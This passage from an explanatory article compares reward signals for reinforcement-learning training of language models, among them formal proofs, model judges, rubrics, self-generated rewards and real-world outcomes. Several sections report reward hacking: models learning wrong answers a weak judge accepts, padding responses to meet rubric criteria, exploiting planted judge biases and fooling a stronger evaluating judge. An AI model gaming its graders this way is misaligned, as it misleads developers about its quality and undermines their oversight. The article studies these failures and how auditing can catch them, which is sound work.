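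Gupta and Joshi's survey has better evidence, from the experiment where a Lean proof of the most common answer worked almost as well as a real answer key. The system had to translate each answer into Lean before trying to prove it, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. Lean's kernel is very unlikely to have accepted invalid proofs, so most of these errors probably came from the translation.

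### Judges with a reference answer

When an expert has written a good answer but a rule can't compare it with the model's, a language model can do so. Su and colleagues tested this with 773,000 school maths questions and 638,000 university exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including law, medicine and economics. They removed the answer options from the university questions and kept the expert's answer as the reference. Reference answers in the maths test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in common maths benchmarks.

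The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the reference answer and the last line of the model's response, then wrote 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. Su and colleagues also tried a reward based on the probability the judge gave its grade. If the judge writes 1 with probability 0.9, the attempt earns 0.9. If it writes 0 with probability 0.7, the attempt earns 0.3. Attempts with the same grade can then earn different rewards.

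The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each set. Its maths score was 43.4% before training. It rose to 57.2% when a rule checked whether the response contained the reference answer, to 58.8% with a 7B judge, and to 62.7% with the 72B judge. When the rule instead gave partial credit for word overlap with the reference, the score fell to 41.7%.

The 72B judge also graded the final test, so part of its advantage may come from responses that happen to suit that judge. However, it agreed closely with GPT-4o about which answers were right. Their agreement was above 0.86 in maths and above 0.88 in the other subjects, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

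In March 2026, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta applied the idea to harder answers. Their Principia Collection has 248,748 graduate-level problems in maths and physics, with answers such as equations, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the problems and attempted each one eight times. The team kept a problem if at least five of the eight answers were equivalent, and used the shared answer as the key.

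Rule checkers handle such answers badly. The one the team tested couldn't recognise −4*n*i and −4i*n* as the same expression. The team then had people label answers on which this checker and OpenAI's o3 had disagreed. On the 168 answers where the human labels agreed, o3 was right 94% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B was right 95% of the time.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on two sets of problems. One was Principia, and the other was DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The untrained model averaged 13.31 across the benchmarks. These are the averages after training:

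| Grader | DeepScaleR problems | Principia problems |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| Specialised 1.5B judge | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of grader changed the result by less than two points when the answers were mostly numerical, but it determined whether the model improved greatly or got worse when they were structured. The 1.5B judge had agreed with people on 83% of the labelled answers, yet the model trained with it fell from 12.5% to 0.42% on the 2024 AIME. About one in six of the labelled answers the judge accepted was wrong. The model may have learned to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept, as in other collapses under a model judge.

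Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a strong judge is crucial for this kind of data, and the table supports that. But the best Principia run beat the best DeepScaleR run by only 1.35 points, so the structured problems added little to the overall average. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote the problems, supplied the answers and graded the attempts, so the smaller model may partly have learned to reproduce its answers. The gains extended to benchmarks from other sources, though, so the smaller model learned more than how to imitate GPT-OSS-120B.

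Grading this way also takes much more computing power than applying a rule. The team used 256 problems per step and 32 attempts per problem for up to 1,000 steps, or up to about 8 million judgments.

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a judge with RL on questions with known answers, then used it to compare several attempts at a task. They report that this worked better than ordinary reward models or rule checkers, including on instruction-following tasks with no single right answer.

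Another method keeps the reference answer but needs no judge. The model writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. In a test that Gupta and Joshi cite, this probability ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model judge and 61% for a rule-based check. However, the reward is too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference.

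### Rubrics

A single reference answer is too narrow for an explanation or a plan, because two good responses can have very little in common. A rubric instead lists what a good response should contain, and a judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the available points that the response earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *m*ⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

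Take Lambert's example of a request to explain opportunity cost. Suppose the model correctly defines it as the value of the best alternative given up, and adds that this can include time as well as money. It then gives an example. Someone spends Saturday studying instead of earning $100 in a shop or $60 babysitting, so the opportunity cost is $160. This is wrong, because the person could have done only one of the two jobs. The cost is $100. A rubric might score the response like this:

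| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Defines it as the value of the best alternative given up | 4 | 4 |
| Gives an example with the right figure | 3 | 0 |
| Explains that it can include time as well as money | 2 | 2 |
| Distinguishes it from money already spent | 1 | 0 |

The reward is 6/10, or 0.6. If three other attempts earn 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the mean is also 0.6, so GRPO gives this response an advantage of zero. If the judge misses the arithmetic mistake, the reward rises to 0.9 and the advantage to about +0.9. The model then becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

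The rubric can also be flawed even if the judge applies it correctly. This one has no penalty for length, so a model could add a sentence for every criterion that might be on the list. The response would score well but be tedious to read.

A 2026 experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey found both problems in medicine. Measured against a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the criteria that responses didn't meet and missed 6.8% of those they did. These rates give a *J* of 0.83, which would be good enough to train with if the errors were random. But as training continued, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that responses didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%.

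A stronger judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the trained model's responses with the original model's without using the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges may have had their own biases, but the result suggests that the model got better at meeting the criteria while its responses got worse overall, which a better judge can't prevent if the rubric leaves out something important.

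Better rubrics help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when the rubric writers had reference answers to work from, and 32.0 when they didn't. This suggests that an expert's answer is useful even when the grader never compares the response with it. Kourabi and Patel write that people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models do it.

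Researchers have also measured how long a model takes to find a judge's weakness. In one experiment from the survey, they planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. They never exploited the other two. Checking with a second judge doesn't always catch this kind of exploitation. In another experiment, models trained against judges that reason before scoring also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. One of these models reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test.

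### Self-generated rewards

A model can also supply its own reward. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the grader treats the most common answer among the model's attempts as correct. Most of the grades can be right even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and none is right. Two give the same wrong answer, and the other 14 are all different. The grader wrongly rewards two attempts but correctly rejects 14, so 88% of its grades are right. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

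The same experiment raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some of that gain may be recall, since the model could complete a fifth of the exam's questions from memory. But several studies have found early gains from majority voting, and such gains are plausible when a model solves a problem often but not every time.

In large-scale training, however, accuracy collapses after these gains, as the model also becomes more consistent in its mistakes. In one run, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

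This damage may not show up in the average score for a while. Across three models in another study, average accuracy held steady or rose even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on only 0.7%.

Majority voting also requires answers that a program can group together, which rules out most writing and planning. Rewards based on confidence avoid this requirement. INTUITOR rewards a model for responses it is confident in, measured by the probabilities it gives to its words. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead compute how much the model's weights would change if it trained on each response. A small change means the response is already typical of the model, so it gets a high reward.

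This measure has a loophole. It averages over tokens whose effects partly cancel out, so longer responses get smaller values even if they are no better. The average gradient size was roughly 180 for responses of about 250 tokens, but 90 for those of about 1,000. Multiplying by the square root of the length gives about 2,850 in both cases. Without this correction, the model's responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

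Wen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on maths problems and tested them on maths and on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects:

| Reward | 3B maths | 3B MMLU-Pro | 7B maths | 7B MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 48.34 | 36.92 | 42.58 | 47.21 |
| Answer key | 59.17 | 38.17 | 67.14 | 43.17 |
| Confidence (INTUITOR) | 57.10 | 24.48 | 66.46 | 43.04 |
| Gradient size | 59.14 | 32.65 | 69.77 | 43.09 |

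In maths, the self-generated rewards worked about as well as rewards based on the answer key. But Qwen2.5 models can also improve a lot with random rewards, so this result is weak evidence that confidence identifies right answers. The confidence reward may mostly draw out what the model already knows, which would fit Rahman and colleagues' finding that such rewards work where pretraining covered the subject well. On the smaller model, the confidence reward also lowered the MMLU-Pro score by more than 12 points, while training with the answer key raised it slightly.

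A reward can also depend on the shape of the reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, group similar steps in a response and link groups that follow one another. They then compute

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}C + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where *C* measures how often the neighbours of a group are linked to each other and *L* is the average number of links between two groups. With *C* = 0.6 and *L* = 1.5, the reward is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Training Qwen3-4B this way raised its average on four maths benchmarks from 64.51 to 72.16, compared with 71.66 with an answer key. The method also improved results on open-ended requests, where majority voting doesn't apply.

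The difference between 72.16 and 71.66 is too small to show that rewarding structure is better than rewarding correct answers. The formula also gives a well-organised argument the same reward whether its conclusion is true or false. It could help get more out of a capable model, but it can't correct a false conclusion.

### Outcomes in the world

Some work can eventually be judged by its real-world results. An experiment succeeds or fails, a predicted event happens or doesn't, and a user keeps or deletes the code that a model wrote. Rewards based on these results don't depend on another model's grading, and they can cover work that nobody knows how to grade in advance.

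Rewards based on real-world outcomes are often slow and expensive to obtain, as with experiments in biology. If a forecast concerns an event three months away, the developer has to wait three months to grade it, and by then the model may have changed so much that the old forecast is a poor guide to what it would do now. Using past events removes the delay, but only if the model hasn't read about them and can't look them up.

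A single outcome can also be misleading. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model makes two forecasts, one of 70% and one of 90%. A common rule gives each forecast the reward

$$R = 1 - (q - o)^2$$

where *q* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it happens, the 90% forecast earns 0.99 and the 70% forecast earns 0.91. If it doesn't, they earn 0.19 and 0.51. The accurate forecast earns 0.04 more on average, but the overconfident one wins seven times out of ten. A developer would need about 84 questions like this for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. More attempts at the same question don't help, because they all share one outcome.

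GRPO makes this worse, because it can produce a bad update even when the outcome is sound. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of +1 and −1. The 90% forecast then gets +1 seven times out of ten and −1 the other three, for an average of +0.4, so training pushes the model toward overconfidence. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this division, avoids the problem.

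Product use gives faster and cheaper feedback. Kourabi and Patel report that carefully selected user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, two companies that make AI coding tools, to post-train competitive models without a large lab's resources. They don't say how the companies turned user behaviour into rewards or how much of the improvement came from it, so this is only modest evidence for using outcomes as a training reward.

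User behaviour is also a noisy measure of quality. Someone may keep faulty code because they haven't tested it, or delete good code because their plans changed. If most users judge responses by how they look, a model can learn to produce responses that look right even when they are wrong, much as it can with a weak judge.

Access to this data is also uneven. Kourabi and Patel point out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets, but in January 2026 they expected internal politics to delay the use of that data in training. Other companies can't easily get the same data, and some sites block outside agents altogether.

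### Comparing the four

| Reward | Correctness | Cost | Range of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Nearly perfect for the formal statement, which may be the wrong one | Cheap to check, but people still have to compare the statement with the intended problem | Mathematics and software with an exact specification |
| Judges and rubrics | Good with a strong judge and an expert's answer; can get worse during training | A model call for each attempt, plus expert writing | Almost any written work |
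| Self-generated | Often useful early, but agreement and confidence can reinforce mistakes | Very cheap | Wide for confidence, but only comparable answers for majority vote |
| Outcomes in the world | Independent of the model, but often noisy | From nearly free for product use to hundreds of dollars or more per experiment | Any work with a result that someone can observe and record |

A developer can combine these methods. A few outside checks can keep majority voting from collapsing, and having experts check a sample of the judge's decisions throughout training could also help with rubrics. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi's survey, an auditing agent that couldn't see the judge's scores flagged all six runs in which the model had learned to exploit the judge.

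The difficulty is greatest for work like the resort slides. Lean can't check them, majority voting can't combine them, and the client reacts to only one version. That leaves developers mainly with rubrics and judges. These can cover nearly everything, but a model can learn to exploit their errors more easily than those of other reward signals.
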